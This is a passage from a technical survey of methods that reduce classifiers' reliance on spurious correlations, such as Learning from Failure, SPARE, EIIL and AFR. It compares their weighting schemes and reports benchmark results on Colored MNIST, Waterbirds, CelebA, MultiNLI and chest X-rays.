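Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the first model, Nam and colleagues replace it with *generalized cross-entropy* (GCE), which other researchers had designed for training on data with wrong labels:

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

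As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at $q = 1$ it is simply $1 - p$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-p^{q-1}$, compared with $-1/p$ for cross-entropy, so the two gradients differ by a factor of $p^q$:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p^q\, \frac{\partial\, \text{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

Nam and colleagues use $q = 0.7$, the value from the original work on wrong labels. When the model gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.9, the example keeps 93% of its gradient. It keeps 62% at a probability of 0.5, 20% at 0.1 and 4% at 0.01. Since networks learn the colour first, they soon give high probabilities to the correct labels of majority images. These images therefore keep most of their influence, which strengthens the reliance on colour.

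Generalized cross-entropy (GCE) reduces the influence of hard examples but does not remove it. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the network's score for the correct class has size $1 - p$, so it is nine times as large for an example at 0.1 as for one at 0.9. With the extra factor, it is still about twice as large. But for an example at 0.01, which the network gets confidently wrong, the gradient is less than half as large as for one at 0.9. With 99 majority images for every minority image, that is enough to keep the network relying on the shortcut. In Nam and colleagues' training curves for Colored MNIST, an ordinary network and a GCE network both reached 100% accuracy on majority images. On minority images, the ordinary network reached about 50%, while the GCE network stayed close to random guessing.

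### Weighting by relative difficulty

The final model trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each example has a weight that depends on how the two models are doing on it. With $\ell_1$ for the first model's cross-entropy loss on an example and $\ell_2$ for the final model's, the weight is

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_1(x)}{\ell_1(x) + \ell_2(x)}$$

Nam and colleagues call this the *relative difficulty* score. Suppose most sevens in the training set are red, and partway through training the final model gives the correct label a probability of 0.60 on both a red seven and a green one, so its loss on each is 0.511.

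- The red seven is a majority example. The first model gives it 0.95, a loss of 0.051, so its weight is 0.051 / (0.051 + 0.511) = 0.09.
- The green seven is a minority example. The first model gives it 0.05, a loss of 2.996, so its weight is 2.996 / (2.996 + 0.511) = 0.85.

The green seven gets about nine times as much weight as the red one. If the final model later assigns probability 0.95 to the correct label for both, the weights become 0.98 and 0.50, and the ratio drops to two. The method therefore has no fixed upweight factor to choose, and a majority example regains weight as the final model learns to fit it as well as the first model does. The first model's confident errors also get more weight than its narrow ones, whereas Just Train Twice upweights all errors equally.

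Both networks start from scratch and train at the same time. For each batch, the algorithm updates the first model with generalized cross-entropy and the final model with the weighted loss. The first model doesn't need a chosen stopping epoch, because its loss is supposed to keep it biased throughout. Training two networks should take roughly twice as much compute as training one, which is well below the compute required for Just Train Twice.

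In practice, the method adds to this formula. Losses on single examples are noisy, so Nam and colleagues replace each loss with a moving average over past training steps. Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that the method also divides each loss by the largest one in its class, and they argue that these stabilizing adjustments distort the weights.

### What the method achieved

On the two artificial datasets, Nam and colleagues varied the majority share of the training data and compared their method with ERM and group DRO. The table gives accuracy on balanced test sets.

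| Majority share | Colored MNIST: ERM | Learning from Failure | Group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10: ERM | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

Learning from Failure beat ERM in every experiment, and it also beat group DRO, which had the group labels. Sagawa and colleagues found on CelebA that group DRO is sensitive to regularization, so it might have scored higher here with different regularization.

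The method loses accuracy on the majority, but overall accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't show this. Only a tenth of the Colored MNIST test images pair a digit with its usual colour. At a 99% majority share, Nam and colleagues report 74.2% accuracy on the minority images alone. Together with the 74.0% overall accuracy, this implies about 72% on the majority images, nearly all of which ERM gets right. On new data with the same mix as the training set, the final model would therefore score about 72% and the ERM model about 99%.

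For CelebA, Nam and colleagues report accuracy averaged over groups rather than worst-group accuracy. In predicting blond hair, their method raised average accuracy on the two minority groups from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. In predicting heavy makeup, again with gender as the spurious attribute, it raised that average from 33.8% to only 45.5%, compared with 50.2% for group DRO.

Nam and colleagues also collected a dataset, Biased Action Recognition (BAR). It has 1,941 training photographs of six actions in their typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall or vaulting against the sky, and 654 test photographs of the same actions elsewhere. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%. Upweighting minority examples can't easily explain this gain, because the training set was meant to contain none. Nam and colleagues attribute it to a focus on relatively hard training images.

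The artificial datasets suit the method particularly well. Nam and colleagues define a biased dataset as one in which the spurious attribute almost determines the label, and only Waterbirds, among the four standard benchmarks, comes close to meeting that definition. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Learning from Failure was barely better than ERM on CivilComments, and its worst-group accuracy falls sharply when developers tune it for average accuracy.

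The deliberate bias is essential to the method. When Nam and colleagues trained the first model with ordinary cross-entropy and left everything else unchanged, accuracy on Colored MNIST with a 99% majority share was 49.9%, compared with 74.0% for the full method and 50.3% for ERM. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 25.2%, 41.4% and 22.7%. An ordinary first model that trains as long as the final one eventually fits the minority examples too. Its losses then become similar to the final model's, so the weights move towards 0.5 for every example. Just Train Twice can use an ordinary first model only because it stops training that model early.

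### Biased first models in language tasks

Language researchers had already trained biased first models, but they built in the bias by hand. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used datasets including MultiNLI, which consists of sentence pairs. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to answer that the second sentence follows from the first when the two share most of their words. The HANS test set exposes this bias with pairs that always share their words, although in half of them the second sentence does not follow.

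For their first model, Clark and colleagues used a simple classifier whose only inputs were measures of word overlap. They weighted each training example by $1 - b$, where $b$ is the probability that this model assigned to the correct label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 69.2%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 0.7 points.

They also tried a *product of experts*, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class, rescales them to sum to one and computes the loss on the result. This loss trains only the final model, which then makes predictions without the biased one. He, Zha and Wang (2019) arrived at the same objective in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* and derived its gradient. The gradient is zero when the biased model is certain and right, so the final model learns nothing from that example, and it is the ordinary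 gradient when the biased model gives every class the same probability.

Weighting examples and multiplying the models' predictions can give quite different results. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues added a symbol to each sentence pair that nearly always ruled out one of the three labels but did not help to choose between the other two. The first model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were almost uniform. On test data where the symbol was random, weighting reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for the product of experts. Nam and colleagues found the opposite on Colored MNIST. Replacing their weights with RUBi, a method that uses the biased model's prediction to mask the final model's, reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 52.4%.

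A hand-built first model requires someone to know the shortcut in advance. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) avoids this by training a copy of the final model on a small random sample of the data, about 2,000 examples for MultiNLI. A single pass over a somewhat larger sample gave a model that followed shortcuts but made most predictions with a probability of only around 0.4. Several passes over a smaller sample raised these probabilities, which matters when the weights depend on them. With the $1 - b$ weighting, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.6%, almost as high as with Clark and colleagues' hand-built model.

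In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) limited the size of the first model instead. They used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, to correct a BERT model with 110 million. After training on MultiNLI, TinyBERT got 99.8% of the HANS pairs right when the second sentence followed from the first and 0.4% when it didn't, so it relied almost entirely on word overlap.

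Sanh and colleagues then categorized 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it predicted a contradiction where the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it predicted that the second sentence followed from the first where the two shared many words. Known shortcuts thus account for 86% of these errors. Ranking errors by confidence may therefore be a better way to find those caused by shortcuts than taking every error, as Just Train Twice does.

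With a product of experts, Sanh and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the pairs whose second sentence does follow, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. A stronger first model made these losses much larger. When the first model had 41 million parameters, the final model got 97% of the pairs that don't follow right but only 3% of those that do, and its MultiNLI accuracy dropped to 28%, below chance for three classes. The first model already classified most of the training data correctly, so the final model learned mainly from the rest.

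### Successors and later tests

Two later methods keep the GCE first model but change how the final model uses it. DisEnt, a 2021 method also known as DFA, splits each image's representation into a core part and a spurious part. It then swaps the spurious parts between images to create new combinations, such as a seven in another digit's colour. Vandenhirtz and colleagues' method, Signal is Harder (SiH), replaces relative difficulty with the weight $(1 - p_1)^q$, where $p_1$ is the first model's probability for the correct label. Setting $q = 1$ would give the weight Clark and colleagues used. SiH also trains a network to reconstruct the images, so users can see what the first model relied on.

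Vandenhirtz and colleagues reran the earlier methods and generated a new version of the dataset for each run. They also included larger minorities than Nam and colleagues did. The table gives balanced test accuracy on Colored MNIST.

| Minority share | ERM | Learning from Failure | DisEnt | SiH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 90.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 82.0% | 89.1% | 85.4% |
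| 5% | 85.5% | 81.2% | 85.5% | 86.1% |
| 1% | 59.4% | 68.9% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| 0.5% | 43.7% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.6% |

Learning from Failure helps when the minority is tiny but hurts accuracy when the minority is larger. At a 20% minority share, it is 25 points worse than ERM. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that colour is no longer the easier feature at that share, so the first model no longer fails mainly on the minority. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure beat ERM up to a minority share of 10%, and it beat SiH at the smallest shares.

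Learning from Failure helped considerably on chest X-rays but tended to overcorrect. Luo, Xu and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one, and averaged the AUCs for the majority and minority images. When 95% of the training images followed the link between source and disease, Learning from Failure raised this average from 59.2% to 78.0%, near group DRO's 79.3%. But its AUC was 86.4% on the minority images and only 69.6% on the majority, the reverse of the usual imbalance. Luo and colleagues' own method, which uses the GCE model to guess each image's source and then corrects the final model's outputs for the imbalance, had a slightly higher average of 78.2%. On images from a third source, Learning from Failure raised the AUC from 68.6% to 88.6%, while feature swapping reached 76.4%.

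Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, explain how such overcorrection can arise. If the first model relies on the source and the final model learns almost only from the first model's failures, the final model can do well by reversing the link between source and disease, without learning to recognize the disease. They instead train the final model to agree with the first model where it is right and disagree where it is wrong.

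They tested this in seven medical scenarios, six of them with chest X-rays. The mean AUC over all test images was 73.8% for ERM, 76.1% for Just Train Twice, 76.7% for Learning from Failure and 80.4% for their own method. Learning from Failure fell below ERM in three of the seven. In one of them, the task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. For patients without a drain, AUC fell from 75.3% to 72.8%. In another, the task was to predict heart disease from abdominal scans. Learning from Failure raised the average of the AUCs for majority and minority patients, but lowered the AUC over all patients from 72.4% to 61.8%.

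In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods, including Learning from Failure, on recognizing emotions in speech. For each emotion, one gender supplied 20 times as many training examples as the other. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the model detects an emotion that is present. With one of the two speech encoders they used, Learning from Failure reduced this gap from 0.19 to 0.18 on podcast recordings and from 0.28 to 0.27 on acted speech. DisEnt and SiH did about as well. Using known gender labels to reweight the examples reduced the gaps to 0.08 and 0.17, although on the podcasts it also made the model less accurate at recognizing the rarer emotions.

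The type of correlation probably explains part of this difference. In Colored MNIST, a colour points to a single digit. In the podcast data, four of the eight emotions come mostly from men and four mostly from women, so gender only narrows the choice to four. A first model that relied on gender alone would have low confidence on nearly every recording, much like Clark and colleagues' model when the added symbol only ruled out one label. Its losses would then barely separate the minority from the majority.

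## Other signals for finding minority examples

Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure can overlook minority examples that the first model already classifies correctly. Other methods look for minority examples using a network's raw outputs, its behaviour on different parts of the data, its record over several epochs, or its response to altered inputs.

### Clustering outputs early in training

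SPARE, a method by Yang, Gan and colleagues, clusters a network's early outputs within each class. It can therefore find minority examples whose outputs differ from those of the rest of their class, even if the network classifies them correctly.

The theory behind SPARE concerns a two-layer network with labels of +1 and −1, in which each input is the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and noise. Early in training such a network is almost linear. After $t$ steps, its responses to the two features, in the direction of class $c$, are roughly proportional to

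$$t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those that have the spurious feature, and $c'$ is the other class. A background therefore affects the output in proportion to how much more often it appears with one class than with the other.

The group counts for Waterbirds show why this helps. Suppose that bird and background are equally strong features and that landbirds have the label +1. Land appears with 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so it raises the output by 3,442 / 4,795, or 0.72. The same calculation for the other features, ignoring noise and any shift common to all images, gives these relative outputs:

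| Group | From the bird | From the background | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | +0.77 | +0.72 | +1.49 |
| Landbirds on water | +0.77 | −0.18 | +0.59 |
| Waterbirds on land | −0.23 | +0.72 | +0.49 |
| Waterbirds on water | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.41 |

This network classifies landbirds on water correctly, so they would not be in its error set. But its outputs for them are well below its outputs for other landbirds, so clustering within the class can still find them. With noise, the gap is less clear, and the proof requires the majority group to be much larger than the minority group.

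A second result covers a slightly later stage. For majority examples, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}R_s/R_c$ to the output, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features. If the background's ratio is a tenth of the bird's, this upper bound is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1.

SPARE then trains the final model by sampling each example with probability proportional to $1/m^{\lambda}$, where $m$ is the size of its cluster. With $\lambda = 1$, the clusters in a class contribute equally. When the clusters are poorly separated, Yang, Gan and colleagues raise $\lambda$ to 2 or 3. They used 3 on Waterbirds, so a cluster one-third the size of another in its class would supply nine times as many training images.

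SPARE reached 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, slightly above group DRO's 89.9% and 88.9% in the same comparison. Better detection explains only part of SPARE's gain over Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice scored 83.1% with its own error set and 86.2% when it upweighted SPARE's groups instead. Switching to SPARE's sampling added the remaining 5.4 points.

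The advantage was larger on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two spurious attributes, the background and a second object such as a stop sign or a cow. When Just Train Twice used errors from the first epoch, accuracy fell by 8.1 points on images with an unusual background and 13.3 points on those with an unusual object. With errors from the second epoch, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points, so correcting for one shortcut made the other worse. SPARE's drops were 5.3 and 3.1 points.

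SPARE adds little to training time. On Waterbirds it took 76 minutes in total, compared with 72 for ERM and more than nine hours for Just Train Twice. However, Yang, Gan and colleagues did use group labels on the benchmarks, choosing the clustering epoch by how well the clusters recovered the known groups in the validation data. This takes less compute than training a final model for every candidate epoch, but it needs the same labels.

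They also tried SPARE without such labels on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad classes. SPARE's clusters suggested a link between insects and green leaves, so the researchers labelled the backgrounds of insect and frog photographs by hand to check. SPARE had found 92.8% of the minority examples, compared with 82.6% for Just Train Twice. The comparison favours SPARE somewhat, because it uses a shortcut that SPARE itself had found. Accuracy on minority frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%, but these percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 test images, which would make the gain three photographs.

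### Splits in which the shortcut changes meaning

Invariant learning methods train on data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for features whose link to the label is the same in all of them. They normally require knowing which environment each example comes from. EIIL, the method in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020), infers the environments instead. It keeps a first model fixed and searches for the split of the training data on which that model's features are least invariant.

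A model's features $\Phi(x)$ are invariant across two environments if the same features imply the same label in both:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x) = h, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h$$

A first model might classify Waterbirds images using only the background. In the training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, and a random split into two environments would leave that share about the same in both. If one environment instead holds every image whose background matches the bird and the other holds the rest, the split exactly separates the majority from the minority. Every bird on water is then a waterbird in the first environment and none is in the second, which is the largest possible violation of invariance. Creager and colleagues prove that this split is a worst case for a model that relies only on the spurious feature.

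To search for it, EIIL gives each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$ and adjusts these probabilities to maximize

$$\left\| \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w\,\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\| \quad \text{at } w = 1$$

The number $w$ scales all of the model's outputs up or down. A model that uses only the background could lower its loss by being more confident on the majority group and less confident on the minority group. These effects partly cancel when an environment mixes the two groups, so separating the groups increases the gradient. The search changes only one number per example. The final model is trained on the inferred environments with group DRO or another invariant method.

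On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. It worked better when the first model had not finished training, so users must also choose when to stop training that model. In later comparisons, Yang, Gan and colleagues list 83.5% for EIIL, and Garg and colleagues list 87.3%. Garg and colleagues credit their figure to the original paper, which reports 78.7%.

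EIIL can also produce the same split as Just Train Twice. The full search was slow on the 269,038 comments in CivilComments, so Creager and colleagues used a simplified version that put the first model's errors in one environment and everything else in the other. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. On Restricted ImageNet, Yang, Gan and colleagues found that the first model's accuracy in one of EIIL's two environments was 0% for all nine classes.

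EIIL's performance depends on what the first model has learned. Creager and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 85% of training images but usually indicated the wrong label in the test set. They randomly flipped some of the labels to control how well the digit's shape predicted the label. With 25% flipped, colour was the better cue in training. ERM relied on it and scored 13.8% on the test set, while EIIL scored 68.4%, close to the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would get. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape was the better cue, so ERM did well and EIIL failed. When Creager and colleagues replaced the first model with a hand-coded one that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

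GIC, the method of Han and Zou, uses a comparison dataset with a different mix of groups from the training data. It trains a classifier to predict an attribute that correlates strongly with the label in the training data but less strongly, or differently, in the comparison data. Combining the predicted attribute with the label gives the groups. On Waterbirds, the background is such an attribute because the validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water. The bird itself isn't, since it predicts the label equally well in both sets.

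This makes GIC less likely to mistake a rare class for a minority group, which may explain why its inferred groups were better than ERM's on CelebA but barely better on Waterbirds. Suitable comparison data is hard to find. In CelebA's standard validation set, men make up 6.0% of blond people, compared with 5.7% in the training set, a difference too small to help the classifier much.

### Mistakes over the course of training

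An error set records a model's mistakes at one point in training. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) tracks them over several epochs. An example is *forgettable* if the model classifies it correctly at one point and incorrectly later, or never classifies it correctly. This removes the need to pick one epoch, but an example that the model learns late and then retains doesn't count as forgettable.

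The networks used as the first model are much smaller than the final BERT model. The simplest averages the word vectors in each sentence, ignoring word order. After five epochs on MultiNLI, 63,390 of the 392,703 training pairs were forgettable for this network, compared with 17,748 for BERT.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues show that the forgettable examples lack the usual shortcuts, though they do not report precision or recall. In the full training set, 31.5% of contradictions contain a negation word, compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the small network's forgettable examples, the shares are 9.9% and 11.5%. Most of this change comes from leaving out contradictions with a negation word. Pairs with a negation word but no contradiction, the rarer combination, make up a barely larger share of the other pairs than in the full training set.

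Even so, training BERT on all the data and then for three more epochs on only these forgettable examples raised its accuracy on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut, from 62.9% to 70.5%. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. The same extra training on a random set of equal size raised HANS accuracy to only 63.6%, and training on BERT's own forgettable examples raised it to 68.9%. Choosing examples by their final loss gave worse results on both tests.

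The small network finds only the shortcuts that it uses itself. Its forgettable examples did not help on a version of MultiNLI designed to be hard for models that read only the second sentence. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead used a first model that read only that sentence, accuracy on this version rose from 76.5% to 78.0%.

Neural classification trees, the method of Garg and colleagues, make the first model's mistakes part of the final model. The procedure has four steps:

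1. Train a classifier for one to three epochs.
2. Within each class, assign the correctly classified examples to an "easy" node and the misclassified ones to a "hard" node.
3. Train the network to predict the node instead of the class, which gives four possible outputs on Waterbirds.
4. Optionally split each node again, according to whether the network predicted it correctly.

The network assigns each new image to the node with the highest score, which indicates both the image's class and whether it resembles the easy or the hard examples. After one split on Waterbirds, the hard nodes received 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land, while the easy nodes received about 90% of the images from each majority group. On CelebA, the hard node for blond people received 73.3% of blond men.

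The trees reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without any group labels, even for choosing their depth. Training took 28 minutes on Waterbirds, compared with 14 for EIIL. A second split lowered worst-group accuracy from 87.8% to 86.8% on Waterbirds and from 86.1% to 82.0% on CelebA. The useful signal therefore comes mostly from a single early set of errors, as in Just Train Twice, but the final model uses those errors differently.

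### Signals from a trained model

Kumar's blurring test works on a fully trained network, even if the network no longer makes any training errors. It is based on the idea that the network handles majority examples with a shared rule but memorizes minority examples one by one, and that memorized predictions are more fragile. The test takes two passes through the network per image and does not require choosing a stopping epoch or score threshold.

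On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The test flagged 462 images in total, of which 169 were minority examples.

Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampled the four sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups. The imperfect labels gave about 82% of the gain from using the true groups, though in a single run on one dataset.

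The false positives seem to have limited the accuracy gain for landbirds on water. Only about a third of the flagged landbirds were on water, so that group made up roughly 9% of the second stage's samples instead of the 25% it would get with true labels. Its accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% when true labels were used.

The result could also have an explanation other than fragile memorization. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps coarse shapes and colours, so it may hide the features of the bird while leaving a forest or a lake recognizable. Blurring would then change predictions based on the bird but not those based on the background. If so, the test would work less well when the shortcut is a fine detail. Kumar did not vary the amount of blur.

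A trained network's uncertainty is another candidate. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, retrain a network's last layer to output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. The predicted probability of class $k$ and the uncertainty are

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k + 1)$$

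With two classes and no evidence, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With nine units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still 0.5, but the uncertainty is 0.1. Unlike the probabilities alone, the uncertainty distinguishes an unfamiliar image from a familiar but ambiguous one.

The method then retrains the last layer again, weighting correctly classified examples by 1 and misclassified ones by $u$. Ye and colleagues describe this as upweighting the errors. But $S$ is never smaller than $K$, so under the formula as printed, $u$ is at most 1 and an error never gets more weight than a correct example. The formula mainly reduces the weight of confident errors, the ones Learning from Failure emphasizes.

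The method reached 92.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, but the uncertainty estimates may have contributed little to these scores. Both rounds of retraining use half of the validation data, and the second samples the classes equally. On Waterbirds, where the validation set is already balanced by background, sampling the classes equally makes the groups nearly balanced without group labels.

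CelebA's validation set has no such balance, and there the method trailed last-layer retraining with known groups by 3.9 points, compared with 0.7 on Waterbirds. MultiNLI's validation set is also skewed, but there the method beat last-layer retraining with known groups, 74.5% to 70.8%, so balanced validation data can't be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues say that uncertainty correlates with group membership on all their datasets, but they do not report how many minority examples it finds.

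### The signals side by side

The table gives minority recall and precision where the evaluations above include them. The recall figures cannot be used to rank the methods because they come from different datasets and, for the trees, describe how the finished model sorts images.

| Signal | When | Group labels used | Minority recall | Minority precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (Just Train Twice) | After 1 to 60 epochs | Validation, for tuning | 49% (Waterbirds) | 46% (Waterbirds) |
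| Clustered outputs (SPARE) | After 1 or 2 epochs on the benchmarks | Validation, to choose the epoch; none on Restricted ImageNet | 92.8% (Restricted ImageNet) | – |
| Least invariant split (EIIL) | From a fixed first model, partly trained on Waterbirds | Validation, for tuning | 78.8% (Restricted ImageNet) | – |
| Attribute whose link to the label changes (GIC) | Before training the final model | Needs comparison data with a different group mix | – | – |
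| Forgettable examples | Over 5 epochs of a small model | None to form the set | – | – |
| Routing by correctness (trees) | After 1 to 3 epochs, then after each further round | None | 82.2% of landbirds on water, 74.4% of waterbirds on land | – |
| Change under blurring | After convergence | None | 70.4% (Waterbirds) | 36.6% (Waterbirds) |
| Uncertainty (Evidential Alignment) | After standard training | None, but needs held-out data with class labels | – | – |

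## Ways to train the second model on the examples found

Most of the methods so far make likely minority examples count more in the second stage, either by multiplying their loss or by sampling them more often. The two give the same training step on average. Repeated sampling makes each epoch longer, as in Just Train Twice. Multiplying the loss avoids this but makes training uneven. On Waterbirds, nearly half of all batches of 64 images would contain no waterbird on land, and in the others, a factor of 100 would let one or two images dominate the step. Both approaches lose their effect if training goes on too long. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early on, but after 1,000 epochs most of the weighted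 networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A network that already fits every training example can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, and the examples nearest the boundary between the classes then determine where that boundary lies, whatever their weights. A penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains that a strong penalty or early stopping keeps the parameters from growing, so the network never reaches the state in which weights stop mattering.

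### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer is a linear classifier that computes the class scores from the features that the earlier layers extract. Networks trained with ERM often learn the core feature well enough, and retraining the last layer with known groups can correct how they use it. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), the method of Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, does this without group labels:

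1. Split the training data at random into 80% and 20%.
2. Train a network with ERM on the 80% until it converges.
3. Run it on the other 20% and compute a weight for each example.
4. Retrain the last layer on the 20% with these weights, leaving the rest of the network fixed.

The split removes the need to stop the first model early. A fully trained network makes almost no mistakes on its own training data, but it still does badly on minority examples it has not seen.

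The weights depend on the probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the first model gives to the correct label of example $i$:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_j}}$$

Here $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$, and $\gamma \ge 0$ sets how strongly the method favours badly predicted examples. With $\gamma = 4$, an image at $\hat{p} = 0.05$ gets 37 times the weight of one in the same class at 0.95, and five times the weight of a narrowly misclassified one at 0.45. At $\gamma = 4.4$, each of the four Waterbirds groups held 15% to 31% of the total weight, while their shares of the images ranged from 1% to 73%.

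With $\phi$ for the parameters of the last layer and $\hat{\phi}$ for their values after the first stage, AFR minimizes

$$\sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \phi) + \kappa\, \lVert \phi - \hat{\phi} \rVert^2$$

The second term pulls the layer towards its old parameters. This limits how much accuracy the majority groups lose and reduces overfitting to a small sample. On Waterbirds, the 20% split has about 959 images, and only about 11 of them show a waterbird on land.

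Weights tend to work better on a last layer than on a whole network, because a single layer often can't fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best weight for the rarer of two classes in an idealized case with normally distributed features and a squared loss. If the rarer class makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the data and there are $\delta$ features per example, the weight that equalizes the two error rates is

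$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

With $\pi = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the required weight is 7, although a weight of 4 would balance the classes. If $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no weight is large enough. AFR on Waterbirds is far outside the range where the formula applies, because the last layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 features as input. Unless many of those features are redundant, the layer could fit all 959 images, which is another reason to stop training early or keep the layer's parameters near their old values.

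The table compares worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in images from two sources.

| Benchmark | Just Train Twice | AFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% (93.3%) | 90.4% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 81.1% (88.0%) | 82.0% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% (78.6%) | 73.4% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 69.3% (91.1%) | 68.7% (89.8%) |
| Chest X-rays | 52.3% (64.2%) | 56.0% (70.1%) |

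Outside Waterbirds and the X-rays, the differences in worst-group accuracy are within a point. The stronger argument for AFR is that it added 6% to the training time of ERM on average, while Just Train Twice added 205%. Tuning widens the gap, because every setting of $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ can reuse the same first model and its stored features, and retraining the layer often takes less than a minute. Part of the gain on Waterbirds doesn't depend on finding the minority, since worst-group accuracy was already well above ERM's with $\gamma = 0$, which only balances the classes.

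On CelebA, AFR has the same problem as Just Train Twice. Blond women are the second-worst group and outnumber blond men by more than ten to one, so a large $\gamma$ gives most of the extra weight to the women, while a small $\gamma$ gives the men too little. With $\gamma = 4$, accuracy on non-blond people dropped. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best group-balancing weights from only the label and the first model's predictions, but it could not balance the groups either. Weights computed from the true groups raised worst-group accuracy to 86%. Better results on CelebA therefore require either more information about the groups or a different way of using the predictions.

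### Pulling the groups of a class together

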